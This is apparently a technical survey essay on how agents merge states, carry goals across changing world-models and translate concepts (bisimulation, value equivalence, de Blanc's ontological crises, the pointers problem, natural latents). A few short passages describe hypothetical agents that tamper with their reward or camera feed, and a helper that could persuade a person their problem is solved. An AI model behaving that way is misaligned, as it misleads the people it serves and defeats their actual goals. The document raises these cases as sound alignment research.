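K(s, t, a) compares where action a leads from s with where it leads from t. It is the cheapest way to turn one set of probabilities into the other, if moving a unit of probability from state u to state w costs d(u, w). Since the definition refers to itself, the agent sets all distances to 0 and recalculates until they settle. Two states end up at distance 0 exactly when they are bisimilar. Ferns and colleagues prove that

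|V(s) − V(t)| ≤ d(s, t) / (1 − γ),

and that if an agent merges only states within ε of a chosen member of the class, no value changes by more than 2ε/(1 − γ)². With a discount of 0.9, that is 200ε.

This guarantee can be very loose. In our example, the rewards contribute 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the distance. To match the outcomes of an attempt, we have to move 0.1 of probability from "task finished" to the second state, at a cost of 0.0959 per unit, and 0.2 from the first state to the second. So

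d = 0.01 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 0.0959 + 0.2d),

which gives d = 0.0227. The two values could then differ by as much as 0.227, although the real difference is 0.017. The formula adds up two differences that mostly cancel out, since an agent that is more likely to succeed now has less left to earn later. A sharper bound for merged states, based on average distances, allows an error of 1.14. This says nothing, because no value in the example can exceed 1.

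Ferns and colleagues tested their bounds on a grid of 25 squares with discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The bounds grew looser as the discount factor rose, but they followed the shape of the true error closely. An agent might therefore use the distances to decide which states to merge first, even when the bounds are too loose to determine when to stop. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) continues the work on versions without a discount.

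*Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) shows that finding the smallest approximately equivalent model is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. A learning agent may be able to avoid calculating distances by learning a short summary of its situation, which it can do by training itself to predict its own next summary. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this can lead to the same classes as bisimulation.

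### World-models that are right only about values

Bisimulation keeps the probabilities correct and discards some of the states. An agent can also keep all the states and let some of the probabilities be wrong. For a policy π and any function v that gives each state a number, define

T_π v(s) = the expected value of r + γ v(next state),

if the agent follows π for one step from s. Grimm and colleagues call two models *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they agree on T_π v for every policy and function in the sets. The agent chooses the sets according to how it plans to use the model.

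To see why this could help, suppose the robot in the elevator can store only one number per button in its model of the lobby. It stores the probability of the red floor and splits the rest evenly between the lobby and the blue floor. The usual learning method, *maximum likelihood*, picks the number that makes the observed trips most probable. The value-equivalent method picks the number that best matches the chance of returning to the lobby, because both colored floors are worth the same. Both methods get button B exactly right, but they differ on button A.

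| Model | A: lobby, red, blue | B: lobby, red, blue | Choice when the lobby pays | Choice when the blue floor pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | A | B |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | B | B |
| Value-equivalent method | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | A | A |

The robot that learned by maximum likelihood presses B in the lobby and gets a value of 6.10 instead of 7.06. The other robot presses A and gets the full 7.06, although its model is badly wrong about both colored floors. (Its model isn't exactly value equivalent either, since it can't represent a probability of 0.6 for the lobby, but it is close enough to rank the buttons correctly.)

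Grimm and colleagues also ran larger tests. In one, an agent moves through four rooms with 68 possible positions, goes in its intended direction 90 per cent of the time, and earns a reward of 1 for entering a square in the corner. In another, with 250 states, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling balls. The researchers collected a million transitions from an agent acting at random, then learned models that had to pass every prediction through a limited number of intermediate groups. Over 30 runs, the value-equivalent models led to better policies than maximum likelihood did at every limit they reported for these tasks, and the advantage was greatest when the limit was tight. However, the agents pursued the same reward that the models were built for, so the tests don't show how well the models would work for another goal.

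As an agent adds policies and functions to its sets, fewer models qualify. If the sets include all policies and all functions, only the true model qualifies. The elevator example needs very few policies and functions, because a model that is right about the lobby and the red floor must also be right about the blue floor.

A follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), requires only that a model give every policy its correct total value. Many false models meet this condition, and an agent that plans with any of them still finds an optimal policy. In the four rooms, one such model contained many diagonal moves that are impossible in the real environment, but the errors cancelled out in the values. An agent with this model has exactly the right expected utilities but fails the strict invariance test badly, and it would give wrong answers about which squares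 it was about to cross.

The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play chess, Go and Atari video games. Its designers trained its model to predict rewards, values and policies, without requiring it to reconstruct what the program observes (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Under some simplifying assumptions, Grimm and colleagues show that this training also reduces the model's error about the value of MuZero's current policy. But the guarantee of optimal planning requires correct values for every policy that picks a definite action in each state. When Grimm and colleagues also trained MuZero on values from its past policies, its median score on 57 Atari games improved.

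### When the agent starts to value a lost distinction

Both methods preserve values only for the rewards the agent considered when merging states. Suppose the robot now earns 1 for reaching the blue floor instead of the lobby. It should press B, because A never takes it there.

The model of the robot that merged the colored floors gives only the probability of reaching one of them, which is 0.4 with A and 0.6 with B. The chance of blue could be anything from 0 to 0.4 with A and from 0 to 0.6 with B, so the robot can't tell which button is better. The robot with the value-equivalent model is worse off because its model gives a definite but wrong answer. It predicts that A reaches the blue floor 50 per cent of the time and B only 40 per cent, so the robot presses A. The maximum-likelihood model is more useful for the new goal, even though it was less useful for the old one.

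*Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) describes a similar merger, in which an agent tracks where the dishes in a room are and how dirty they are, but ignores the wallpaper. This is safe unless the agent's task depends on the wallpaper, such as finding the room with the striped wallpaper.

Dean and Givan's algorithm accepts any starting division of states, so an agent can begin with separate classes for everything it might come to value. The merged model then gives the right values for any reward that depends only on those classes and the action taken. But the agent has to list in advance what it might value, and predicting each item may require further distinctions. In the elevator example, no states can be merged once red and blue are separated.

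The agent can also keep the fine model beside the coarse one, plan with the coarse model, and merge the states again whenever its rewards change. This works for any reward it can express in the fine vocabulary, and it seems the better choice for an agent whose goals may change. Planning takes less effort, but the agent must still learn and store the fine model. A model of 1,000 states needs a million transition probabilities for each action, and the time to find which states can be merged grows with the cube of the number of states. Agents that use value-equivalent models often do so because they can't represent the true model.

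Even a fine-grained model contains only the distinctions the agent recorded. If the robot's camera records only in black and white, and the red and blue walls look equally dark, the robot has merged the two floors before it builds a model.

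## Carrying a goal into a new world-model

When an agent adopts a better model, the states its goal refers to may not exist in that model. De Blanc's agent defined its temperature goal in terms of moving atoms, then replaced that model with quantum physics. It now predicts its observations better, but it can't tell which of the futures it predicts are good. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

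People have such crises too. *Ontological Crisis*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and whose goals may then stop making sense. Some discoveries about what exists are less disruptive. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* distinguishes coming to believe in one particular thing, such as a dog called Fido, from concluding that there are no dogs because the whole category is an illusion. An agent that wants to look after dogs can keep that goal when it learns about Fido, but if it concludes that there are no dogs, it has to work out what to look after instead.

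### A map from new states to old ones

De Blanc's method translates the goal using only the old and new models. It applies to *finite-state models*, which have finitely many states that the agent never observes directly. At each step, the agent acts and the model moves to a state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state. The agent then makes an observation, whose probability depends only on the new state. For each action x, a matrix T(x) contains the probabilities of moving between states, and a matrix A contains the probabilities of each observation in each state. The old model's matrices are T₀(x) and A₀, and the new model's are T₁(x) and A₁. Both models have the same actions and observations, because these belong to the agent's body.

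The agent looks for a map φ that gives, for each new state s, a probability φ(o|s) to each old state o. It then assigns the new state the utility

U₁(s) = Σ φ(o|s) · U₀(o),

where the sum runs over the old states. In words, the agent translates the new state into its old terms and applies its old utility function to the result.

De Blanc wants φ to meet three requirements. It should depend only on the structure of the models, not on the labels of their states. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that their states match one for one with the same probabilities throughout, φ should be such a match. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should be close to such a match. The last requirement matters most in practice, since an agent has no reason to exchange a model for an isomorphic one. De Blanc expects it to apply because two models of the same reality should resemble each other. That may be optimistic,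 since the value-equivalent models in the previous section supported good plans despite containing many impossible moves.

To measure the resemblance, de Blanc adds a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones, and borrows from bisimulation the idea that each model should be able to simulate the other. To predict what action x does in the new model, the agent can translate its state with φ, apply T₀(x), and translate the result back with ψ. So ψT₀(x)φ should be close to T₁(x), and φT₁(x)ψ should be close to T₀(x). The models should also agree about observations, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁ψ to A₀. The distance is relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over the columns of each matrix. The agent chooses φ and ψ to minimize

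Σ [KL(T₁(x)‖ψT₀(x)φ) + KL(T₀(x)‖φT₁(x)ψ)] + KL(A₁‖A₀φ) + KL(A₀‖A₁ψ),

where the sum runs over the actions. (The formula in the paper has an extra map in each of the last two terms, which gives matrices of the wrong size. This version follows de Blanc's description in words.)

De Blanc searched for the maps by hill-climbing. The program starts from random maps and keeps making changes that reduce the total until it finds no further improvement. It can get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall, so he ran it ten times and kept the best result.

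### A corridor with an extra cell

In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc thinks it should still go to the right end, although there is a weak case for the cell to the left of that, since the corridor is longer than expected.

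The table shows the map the program found. The third column gives the translated utilities for de Blanc's goal. The last two columns apply the same map to two other goals, standing in old cell 3 and being as far right as possible (where the old cells are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3).

| New cell | Translates as | Goal: right end | Goal: old cell 3 | Goal: far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | old cell 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
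| 2 | old cell 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | old cell 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 | 1.495 |
| 4 | old cell 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 (right end) | old cell 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The right end gets a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as de Blanc wanted. The new ends match the old ones because the agent can see when it is at an end. New cell 4 matches old cell 3 because each is one step from the right end. New cell 3, unlike any old cell, is two steps from both ends, so the map divides it between the two inner old cells.

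An agent whose goal was old cell 3 would now go to new cell 4. That is reasonable if it wanted to be one step from the right end. But old cell 3 was also two steps from the left end, and an agent that cared about this should go to new cell 3. Both descriptions picked out the same cell in the old model, so the old utility function doesn't record which one the agent cared about.

De Blanc notes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the old model's cells, since the end cells always return to themselves and the inner cells do so with a probability of about 0.85. But the new model's middle cell returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276, so the old model preserves little about it. (The paper gives old cell 3 a probability of 0.137 of coming back as cell 1, but multiplying the two maps gives about 0.001.)

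These losses can accumulate over several changes of model. Suppose an agent wants to stand in the second of four cells, comes to believe there are only three, and then returns to the four-cell model. If the first map treats the two old inner cells alike, the middle of the three cells is worth 0.5. When the agent translates back from the three-cell model, it values both inner cells at 0.5 and no longer prefers the second. It avoids this if it always translates from its original utility function. De Blanc's preferred design would do this, because the programmer writes down a family of possible models and translates the original goal into all of them before switching the agent on.

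In the online discussion that jimrandomh started with *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* (2011), one reader asked why the method uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes when its two arguments are swapped. The criterion mostly avoids this problem because it compares each model with the other and adds the results, so the total doesn't depend on which model comes first. Another reader thought it premature to look for an algorithm while so many philosophical questions remained open. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models.

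The corridor is also an easy case. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that people have treated several problems of different difficulty as one. One group concerns granularity, or how finely a model divides the world. Adding a cell to a corridor seems to belong to this group, whereas replacing atoms with quantum fields changes what kinds of things the model contains.

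One could judge a translation by the agent's choices instead. srconstantin, in *Extension & Universality*, suggests that the best decision should remain the best after a good change of ontology, but doesn't make this claim precise. The corridor agent passes this test because it still walks right. But new models usually come with new evidence, which often should change decisions. A doctor who discovers that a disease is really two diseases should stop giving both groups the same drug if it helps only one.

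### A ball that nobody will see

Requiring labels to be irrelevant causes a problem when only a label distinguishes the state the agent values. The following example is an inference from de Blanc's criterion and does not appear in his paper.

A sealed box contains a red or a blue ball. Nobody will ever open it, and the color affects nothing that the agent can observe. The agent values red at 1 and blue at 0. A button on the box swaps the ball for one of the other color. The agent then adopts a new model with two states, p and q. As in the old model, the button switches between the states, and both states give the same observations.

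If φ takes p to red and q to blue, the models match exactly and de Blanc's total is 0. The total is also 0 if φ takes p to blue and q to red, because swapping the two states changes no transition or observation. The criterion therefore has two perfect solutions, which give opposite goals. Hill-climbing could end at either, depending on its random starting point. An agent that averaged the two goals would value both states at 0.5 and have no preference between them.

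Suppose p is the state with the red ball, and the new model correctly gives it a probability of 0.9. With the right map, the agent leaves the button alone. With the swapped map, it presses the button, and the probability of a red ball falls from 0.9 to 0.1. If the agent had also used the swapped map to translate its old probabilities, it would have given q a probability of 0.9 and left the button alone. Lewis's vault works the same way, since swapping beliefs and desires together leaves behavior unchanged. The danger comes from combining a translated goal with probabilities from another source.

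The agent could also try to match probabilities. If it gave red a probability of 0.9 before and the new model gives p the same probability, then p is probably red. That fails if the colors were equally likely. A trace of the color in the agent's observations works better. If the agent saw the ball before someone sealed the box, both models need a state in which a red ball is visible, and the agent can identify the sealed red state as the one that follows it. Without such a trace, any method that uses only structure will face the same tie, much as Putnam's swap of the lamp and the door left every sentence's truth value unchanged.

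Scientists often don't have to reconstruct the map, because the new theory explains the old one. The theory that heat is molecular motion, for example, includes a formula for temperature. An agent could tell p from q using a record of how it built the new model from the old one. De Blanc's method is for agents that have only the two finished models.

### Goals that need no translation

An agent could avoid ontological crises by caring only about its own observations. AIXI does this, since its goal is to receive as much reward as possible through a fixed channel. Observations are the same in every model, so the goal carries over unchanged. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent want it to change the world, and its reward is only a sign that it has done so. The agent may find it easier to manipulate the reward than to make the change. Replacing the agent's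 sensors could also disrupt the goal, and de Blanc leaves that case open.

In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) proposed a test case for goals about the outside world. The task is to specify an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. He chose diamond because it can be defined physically, as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. *Ontology identification problem*, also from the online reference work Arbital, considers several designs. In one, the agent wants its camera to show diamonds, so it can build a machine that takes control of the camera and shows it pictures of them. If digging finds a diamond 60 per cent of the time and the machine always works, the agent will build the machine.

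Another way to avoid translation is to keep the original ontology permanently. Arbital describes a hypothetical version of AIXI that considers only universes made of classical atoms. It can calculate what its camera would show in any such universe and count the diamonds there directly. In our universe, this agent eventually sees the results of quantum experiments. The simplest explanation it can form is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to its camera. It then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer, and its behavior is hard to predict.

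Arbital points out that the agent would behave the same way even if it could believe in quantum physics, as long as it gave all universes made of quarks the same utility. Suppose it gives such universes a probability of 0.999 and universes with the giant computer 0.001. One action would make a million diamonds out of quarks, and another would make a single diamond outside the computer, if the computer exists. Diamonds made of quarks count for nothing, so the first action has an expected utility of 0 and the second 0.001. The agent chooses the second, so its whole behavior depends on a possibility it considers almost certainly false.

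*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* raises a further doubt about "locking" an ontology, because an agent that can't form new concepts may be limited in what it can learn. The agent could avoid this limit by predicting with whatever concepts work best and using the old ones only to assign value, but it would still need φ to translate every predicted future into the old concepts.

### Finding the carbon

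Most people would expect a sensible diamond maker to learn nuclear physics, conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons surrounded by electrons, and keep making diamonds. *Ontology identification* is the problem of designing an agent that does this. Arbital divides the difficulty into two parts. The designers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, and even if they do, they may not know how the agent's model represents them. Ordinary AIXI illustrates the second part. It predicts its camera's input with whatever programs work, and one of these might simulate every atom in the world in detail, but no general rule exists for counting the diamonds in an arbitrary program.

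The problem may arise well before the agent discovers new physics. A realistic agent would describe the world at several levels, thinking in terms of wings when designing an airplane and atoms when doing chemistry. If it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds, a goal written for the old representation could fail even though the agent's beliefs about matter hadn't changed.

Even a successful translation can require new decisions about value. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but those of carbon-14 have eight. The old model had a single category, carbon, for both kinds of atom, so composing the old utility function with φ gives them the same value. But the agent's goal was defined without this distinction, so the agent may still have to decide whether the difference matters. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. We may know all the relevant facts about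 its brain and still have to decide how much to care about it.

This makes it puzzling how an agent could learn the right translation from facts alone. *Implications of automated ontology identification* considers an automatic method that succeeds with a limited set of human answers to factual questions, even though success requires understanding our values. The answers contain no information about values, so it is unclear where that information came from. One reply is that it came from the assumption that a true boundary exists between the cases, but that moves the problem to whoever makes the assumption.

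The agent could also ask its programmers about carbon-14, but only if it can find them. If its goal describes programmers as things made of carbon atoms, a new theory of physics can make them as hard to identify as diamonds.

### Heat and moving particles

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* considers someone who values warmth in the world for its own sake and learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. It recommends concluding that heat exists and is made of parts, rather than that there is no real heat and therefore nothing left to value. If X turns out to consist of Y, we should by default feel about Y as we felt about X. For de Blanc's agent, this would mean valuing whatever temperature turns out to be in quantum physics.

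The article presents rescuing the goal as advice about what to value, not as a discovery. An agent can be consistent whether it stops caring about warmth or values the motion of particles, so consistency alone doesn't determine which of these a confused agent should become. The argument for rescuing the goal is that it seems senseless to end up valuing nothing just because our built-in concepts don't match the lowest level of the world. One way to find the rescued goal is to ask what you would value if you had always known what heat was.

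I find no gap in this advice for socks, which are obviously just woven threads, but it is less useful for an agent that hasn't yet identified Y.

The owner of the sealed box can decide to value whatever red turns out to be and still not know whether that is p or q. The advice is also harder to apply when one old concept covered several things. Someone who valued the "heat" of chili peppers and of fireplaces as one kind of warmth may learn that the two have little in common. By default both keep their value, but the discovery could also be a reason to care about only one.

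### Valuing what nobody observes

Many ordinary goals resemble the ball in the box. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that people mostly value latent variables in their own world-models, such as trees, cars and other people, which they infer from light and sound. We care about the actual state of these things, not just our estimate of it. For example, someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, even if they never find out whether the friend is. The *pointers problem* is to identify what, if anything, in the world or in another agent's model corresponds to these variables.

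A person's behavior often can't reveal such values. Suppose your utility is your neighbors' happiness plus w times the happiness of a stranger you will never affect. If you can raise one neighbor's happiness by 3 or another's by 2, you will choose the first whatever w is. An AI system that helps you might be able to affect the stranger. If it can raise a neighbor's happiness by 3 or the stranger's by 2, it should help the stranger if w is above 1.5, but it can't determine from your past behavior whether w is that high.

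Wentworth describes a dilemma in which the helper may predict badly if it uses your world-model, but a better model may not contain the variables you value. Some of those variables may not correspond to anything, as when someone values the happiness of ghosts, but others clearly do. For example, "tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree tells you about others, so even an alien with very different concepts could discover that pattern.

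Abram Demski's 2021 reply, also titled *The Pointers Problem*, distinguishes this mismatch of ontologies from related difficulties, such as inferring values from behavior and keeping a helper from manipulating the people it serves. Demski's main example is depression. People talk about it as a hidden condition that causes symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another.

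Two models may agree on all observations without settling what to do, as in this example with invented numbers. In the person's model, half of all people are depressed, and depression raises the probability of each of two symptoms, poor sleep and low mood, from 0.2 to 0.8. The helper's model doesn't include depression. In that model, half of all people sleep badly, and low mood has a probability of 0.68 in those who do and 0.32 in those who don't.

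| Symptoms | Share of people in both models | Chance of depression in the person's model |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Poor sleep only | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Low mood only | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.34 | 0.06 |

Suppose that the only treatment is a drug that permanently removes both symptoms but, in the person's model, does not affect depression. The two models still make the same predictions about everything anyone will observe. The person wants a patient with both symptoms not to be depressed. If the helper translates this goal using the last column, it expects the drug to raise the chance of success from 0.06 to 0.94, whereas in the person's model the chance stays at 0.06.

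The helper makes this mistake because it gives "neither symptom" the same meaning regardless of how the patient reached that state. It could record who has taken the drug and translate those cases separately, but it has no reason of its own to do so because the record wouldn't improve any of its predictions. A treatment that improved only sleep would distinguish the two models, since the helper's model predicts that mood would improve too and the person's model doesn't. Without such a test, more data won't show which model is right.

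Demski doubts that the helper should always look for the best translation, because there may be no good one. De Blanc's criterion has this weakness, since some pair of maps will have the lowest total even if every pair is bad. An agent could refuse to act on any pair whose total exceeds a limit, but someone would have to set that limit.

Demski's alternative starts from the person who wants help. You might trust an outstanding psychiatrist to recognize depression better than you can, even if you can't understand the psychiatrist's theory. In the same way, the helper should use models that, in your judgment, track the things you care about. The models have to track the truth and not your opinion, or the helper could succeed by convincing you that the depression is gone. In the example, a person who understood the drug would reject the helper's translation. But this approach relies on people's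 judgment of what counts as tracking something, and Demski accepts that this judgment is subjective for a variable that may not exist.

People sometimes don't trust their own judgment. Demski imagines a society whose members justify honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives by the need to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. If they learn that there are no ghosts, they could keep these values without the justification, drop everything the ghosts had justified, or try to work out what they would have valued anyway. A helper might be able to predict which they would choose. But if they expect to be too shaken to choose well, the helper can't infer from that prediction what they would want on reflection. One reader replied that most people's values don't depend on any single such belief, so losing one would leave their values in place.

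Better access to people's world-models would not by itself solve the pointers problem. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem showing that an observer who knows an agent's goals can recover a causal model of the agent's environment from its competent behavior. The recovered model has to use some set of latent variables, and the survey raises the question of whose variables these are. Its first answer is natural latents, variables that must translate between models under certain conditions.

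## When two agents' concepts can be translated

An agent that values the color of a ball in a sealed box can't carry its goal into a new world-model, because neither model's predictions depend on which state is red. Suppose instead that two cameras photograph the ball before the box closes. Any model that predicts the photographs correctly has to account for both always showing the same color. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) turns this idea into a theorem about when one agent's latent variable must have a counterpart in another agent's model. Quine's rival theories suggest that agreement on observations isn't enough to guarantee a counterpart, so the theorem adds two conditions.

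Alice and Bob each have a model of two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as the two photographs. Alice's model contains a latent variable A, and Bob's contains a latent variable B. They agree on the observables, which means that they give every combination of X₁ and X₂ the same probability. Both latents also satisfy *mediation*: to someone who knows the latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent. For Alice's latent, this means

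P(x₁, x₂|a) = P(x₁|a) · P(x₂|a).

The remaining condition, *redundancy*, is that each observable alone determines the latent: A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The ball's color meets both conditions if the photographs have nothing else in common, for example if each shows the ball and a speck of dust unrelated to the speck in the other. Wentworth and Lorell use the term *natural latent* for a latent that meets both conditions.

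The theorem assumes that agreement and mediation hold for both agents. Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain that her latent A is a function of Bob's latent B, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if A is redundant.

### Both directions of the proof

Suppose first that A is redundant. Alice is certain that f₁(X₁) equals f₂(X₂), and since Bob agrees with her about the observables, he is certain of it too. Given any value b of his latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also independent. But they are always equal, which means that for every value a,

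P(A = a|b) = P(f₁(X₁) = a|b) · P(f₂(X₂) = a|b) = P(A = a|b)².

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares. Bob's latent therefore leaves no doubt about A, which makes A a function of B.

For the other direction, suppose A is a function of every latent that Bob might use. Bob can use the whole first photograph, X₁, as his latent. It satisfies mediation trivially, because someone who already knows X₁ can't learn anything more about it from X₂. A must therefore be a function of X₁. By the same argument, A must be a function of X₂, so it satisfies redundancy.

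Alice's own latent has to satisfy mediation because it could otherwise be a constant, an issue that came up when readers discussed the paper. A constant always translates, since it is a function of anything, but it contains no information about the photographs.

The theorem guarantees translation in only one direction. Bob's latent may contain the ball's color and the dust on the first photograph, and Alice can't recover the dust from the color. If both agents use natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, so the two concepts differ only by a renaming. In either case, predictions about A pass the strict invariance test because A is a function of X₁, so both agents give each of its values the same probability, even after learning the same fact about the photographs.

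### When the match is only approximate

Exact redundancy is rare, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how far each condition fails. Their unit is the *bit*, the uncertainty about one toss of a fair coin. Let H(A|X₁) be the average uncertainty about A that remains after learning X₁, and let r₁ and r₂ be this redundancy error for the two observables. The mediation error m is the information that X₁ and X₂ still give about each other once B is known. They prove with diagrams that

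H(A|B) ≤ m + r₁ + r₂.

We can also get this bound by splitting the uncertainty about A that remains once B is known into two parts. The first is the uncertainty that would remain if we also learned X₁, which is at most r₁. The second is the uncertainty that learning X₁ would remove. Because X₂ nearly determines A, this second part is at most the information X₁ gives about X₂ once B is known, which is m, plus the uncertainty about A that X₂ leaves, which is at most r₂.

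In their example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so m is 0. The second batch almost always has the same median as the first, and the average uncertainty about the first median after seeing the second batch is 0.058 bits. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. Such coins have a prior probability of about 0.06, and for them the uncertainty is close to a full bit.

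If both redundancy errors are set to 0.058, the theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. But the first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of the errors is 0 and the bound drops to 0.058 bits. A calculation with the normal distribution gives a true value of about 0.041 bits.

The median is redundant, but it is far from a natural latent. By the same kind of calculation, the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than 1 of them. If Carol instead notes which tenth of the range contains the proportion of heads, her concept accounts for about 2.9 bits. But a finer concept is harder to read off each observable. The batches can now disagree at nine boundaries instead of one, which raises the redundancy error to about 0.44 bits.

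### From bits to a goal

Wentworth and Lorell don't say what such an error would do to an agent's goal. The following derivation is an addition to their paper. Suppose Alice's utility depends only on A, and Bob, who knows only B, has to guess A on her behalf. Let e be the probability that his best guess is wrong. If e is at most 1/2, his uncertainty is at least that of a coin that lands heads with probability e. As e rises from 0 to 1/2, the uncertainty about such a coin rises from 0 to 1 bit along a curve that never falls below the straight line 2e. If e is above 1/2, no value of A has a probability above 1 − e, so the uncertainty is at least −log₂(1 − e), which is again more than 2e. Averaging over B gives

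e ≤ H(A|B)/2.

With an error of 0.12 bits, Bob guesses wrong at most 6 per cent of the time, and in Carol's example about 1.3 per cent of the time. If Alice's utility runs from 0 to 1, Bob's calculated expected utility for a bet on the median is off by at most 0.06, so he can rank two bets in the wrong order only if their true values differ by less than 0.12.

This bound is an average over all coins, so it doesn't protect someone who bets only on certain ones. If people ask Bob to bet only when a coin looks almost fair, he can be wrong nearly half the time without exceeding the bound. His actions also must not change how A and B are related, which matters a lot for agents that do more than bet.

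### Two bits with no concept in common

Sometimes no natural latent exists. Let X₁ and X₂ be two fair bits that agree with probability 0.8. A redundant latent requires f₁(X₁) to equal f₂(X₂) with certainty. All four combinations of the bits are possible, so f₁ and f₂ must both equal the same constant. A constant latent fails mediation because the bits are correlated.

The obvious candidates are not good approximations either. If Alice uses X₁ as her latent, mediation holds exactly, but X₂ leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty about it. If she uses a constant, redundancy holds exactly, but the latent explains none of the 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits of information that X₁ and X₂ share. If Alice uses X₁ and Bob uses X₂, both latents satisfy mediation and the two agents agree on every prediction, but each is wrong about the other's latent a fifth of the time.

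Demski's example of depression has the same problem. With the invented numbers from the previous section, depression satisfies mediation between poor sleep and low mood. In the helper's model, poor sleep can serve as the latent. Both models agree on the symptoms, so only the redundancy condition fails. Someone who sleeps badly is depressed with probability 0.8, which leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty about whether they are depressed.

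More symptoms would help. Suppose depression has eighteen symptoms, each as informative as poor sleep and independent of the others given depression, and we sort them into two groups of nine. Each group alone leaves only about 0.084 bits of uncertainty about depression. Any other latent that satisfies mediation between the groups then determines depression to within 0.17 bits, so a helper that uses such a latent could identify the depressed patients with an error of at most about 8 per cent. Wentworth and Lorell recommend such grouping for the 1,000 rolls of a biased die. Their bound gets worse as the number of observables grows, so two batches of 500 rolls give a much better bound than 1,000 single rolls.

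### What the agents must already share

Agreement on predictions is a strong assumption for an agent that has just replaced its world-model, since it probably switched to get better predictions. But Alice and Bob need to agree only about X₁ and X₂. A physicist who wants a concept to survive the next theory can look for two parts of the world that the current theory already predicts correctly. If the concept is a natural latent over those parts, it will be a function of whatever the new theory uses to explain how the two parts are connected.

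The agents must agree exactly on what they expect to observe, which readers of the paper recognized as a weakness. The error terms allow for approximate mediation and approximate redundancy, but not for small differences in these expectations. Suppose Bob gives a probability of 0.01 to a malfunction that Alice considers impossible. If the malfunction would make the first observable show an unrelated string of 1,000 random bits, that possibility alone can add about 10 bits to the redundancy error in Bob's model. Wentworth has said that another version of the theory based on Solomonoff's approach avoids this problem.

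Alice and Bob must also divide what they observe in the same way. Suppose Bob divides the data from the photographs into the whole first photograph and the speck of dust on the second. This loses no information, because the color is always the same in both photographs. But the two parts are now independent, so a constant satisfies mediation, and Alice's color is not a function of a constant. Bob can still see the color in the first photograph, but his latent is not guaranteed to contain it. The theorem was meant to make the choice of vocabulary harmless, but its guarantee depends on the choice of observables, which raises the same problem.

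Mediation requires the observables to be independent only in each agent's own model, so it is easier to satisfy than it may seem. Still, some useful models don't satisfy it. For example, a value-equivalent model like the elevator robot's may leave much of the connection between two observations unexplained.

Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell point out that the agents still have to work out which words stand for which latents. The second half of the proof shows that this can be hard. If Bob's latent is the first photograph, the translation is f₁, and finding it means learning to recognize a red ball in a photograph. Someone who wants to count the diamonds in an unfamiliar program faces a similar task, even if some function maps the program's states to the number of diamonds.

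### Which outcomes leave enough traces

Whether an agent's goal can be translated into another agent's concepts depends on how many separate records of the thing it values exist in the world. The table gives the redundancy error for examples discussed so far. Where the two observables have different errors, it gives the larger one.

| What the agent values | The two observables | Redundancy error in bits |
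|---|---|---|
| The ball's color when photographed | Two photographs | 0 |
| Whether most of the first 1,000 flips were heads | Two batches of 1,000 flips | 0.058 |
| Whether a patient is depressed | Two groups of nine symptoms | 0.084 |
| Whether a patient is depressed | Poor sleep and low mood | 0.722 |
| The color of a ball nobody has seen, with even chances of red and blue | Any two observations | 1 |

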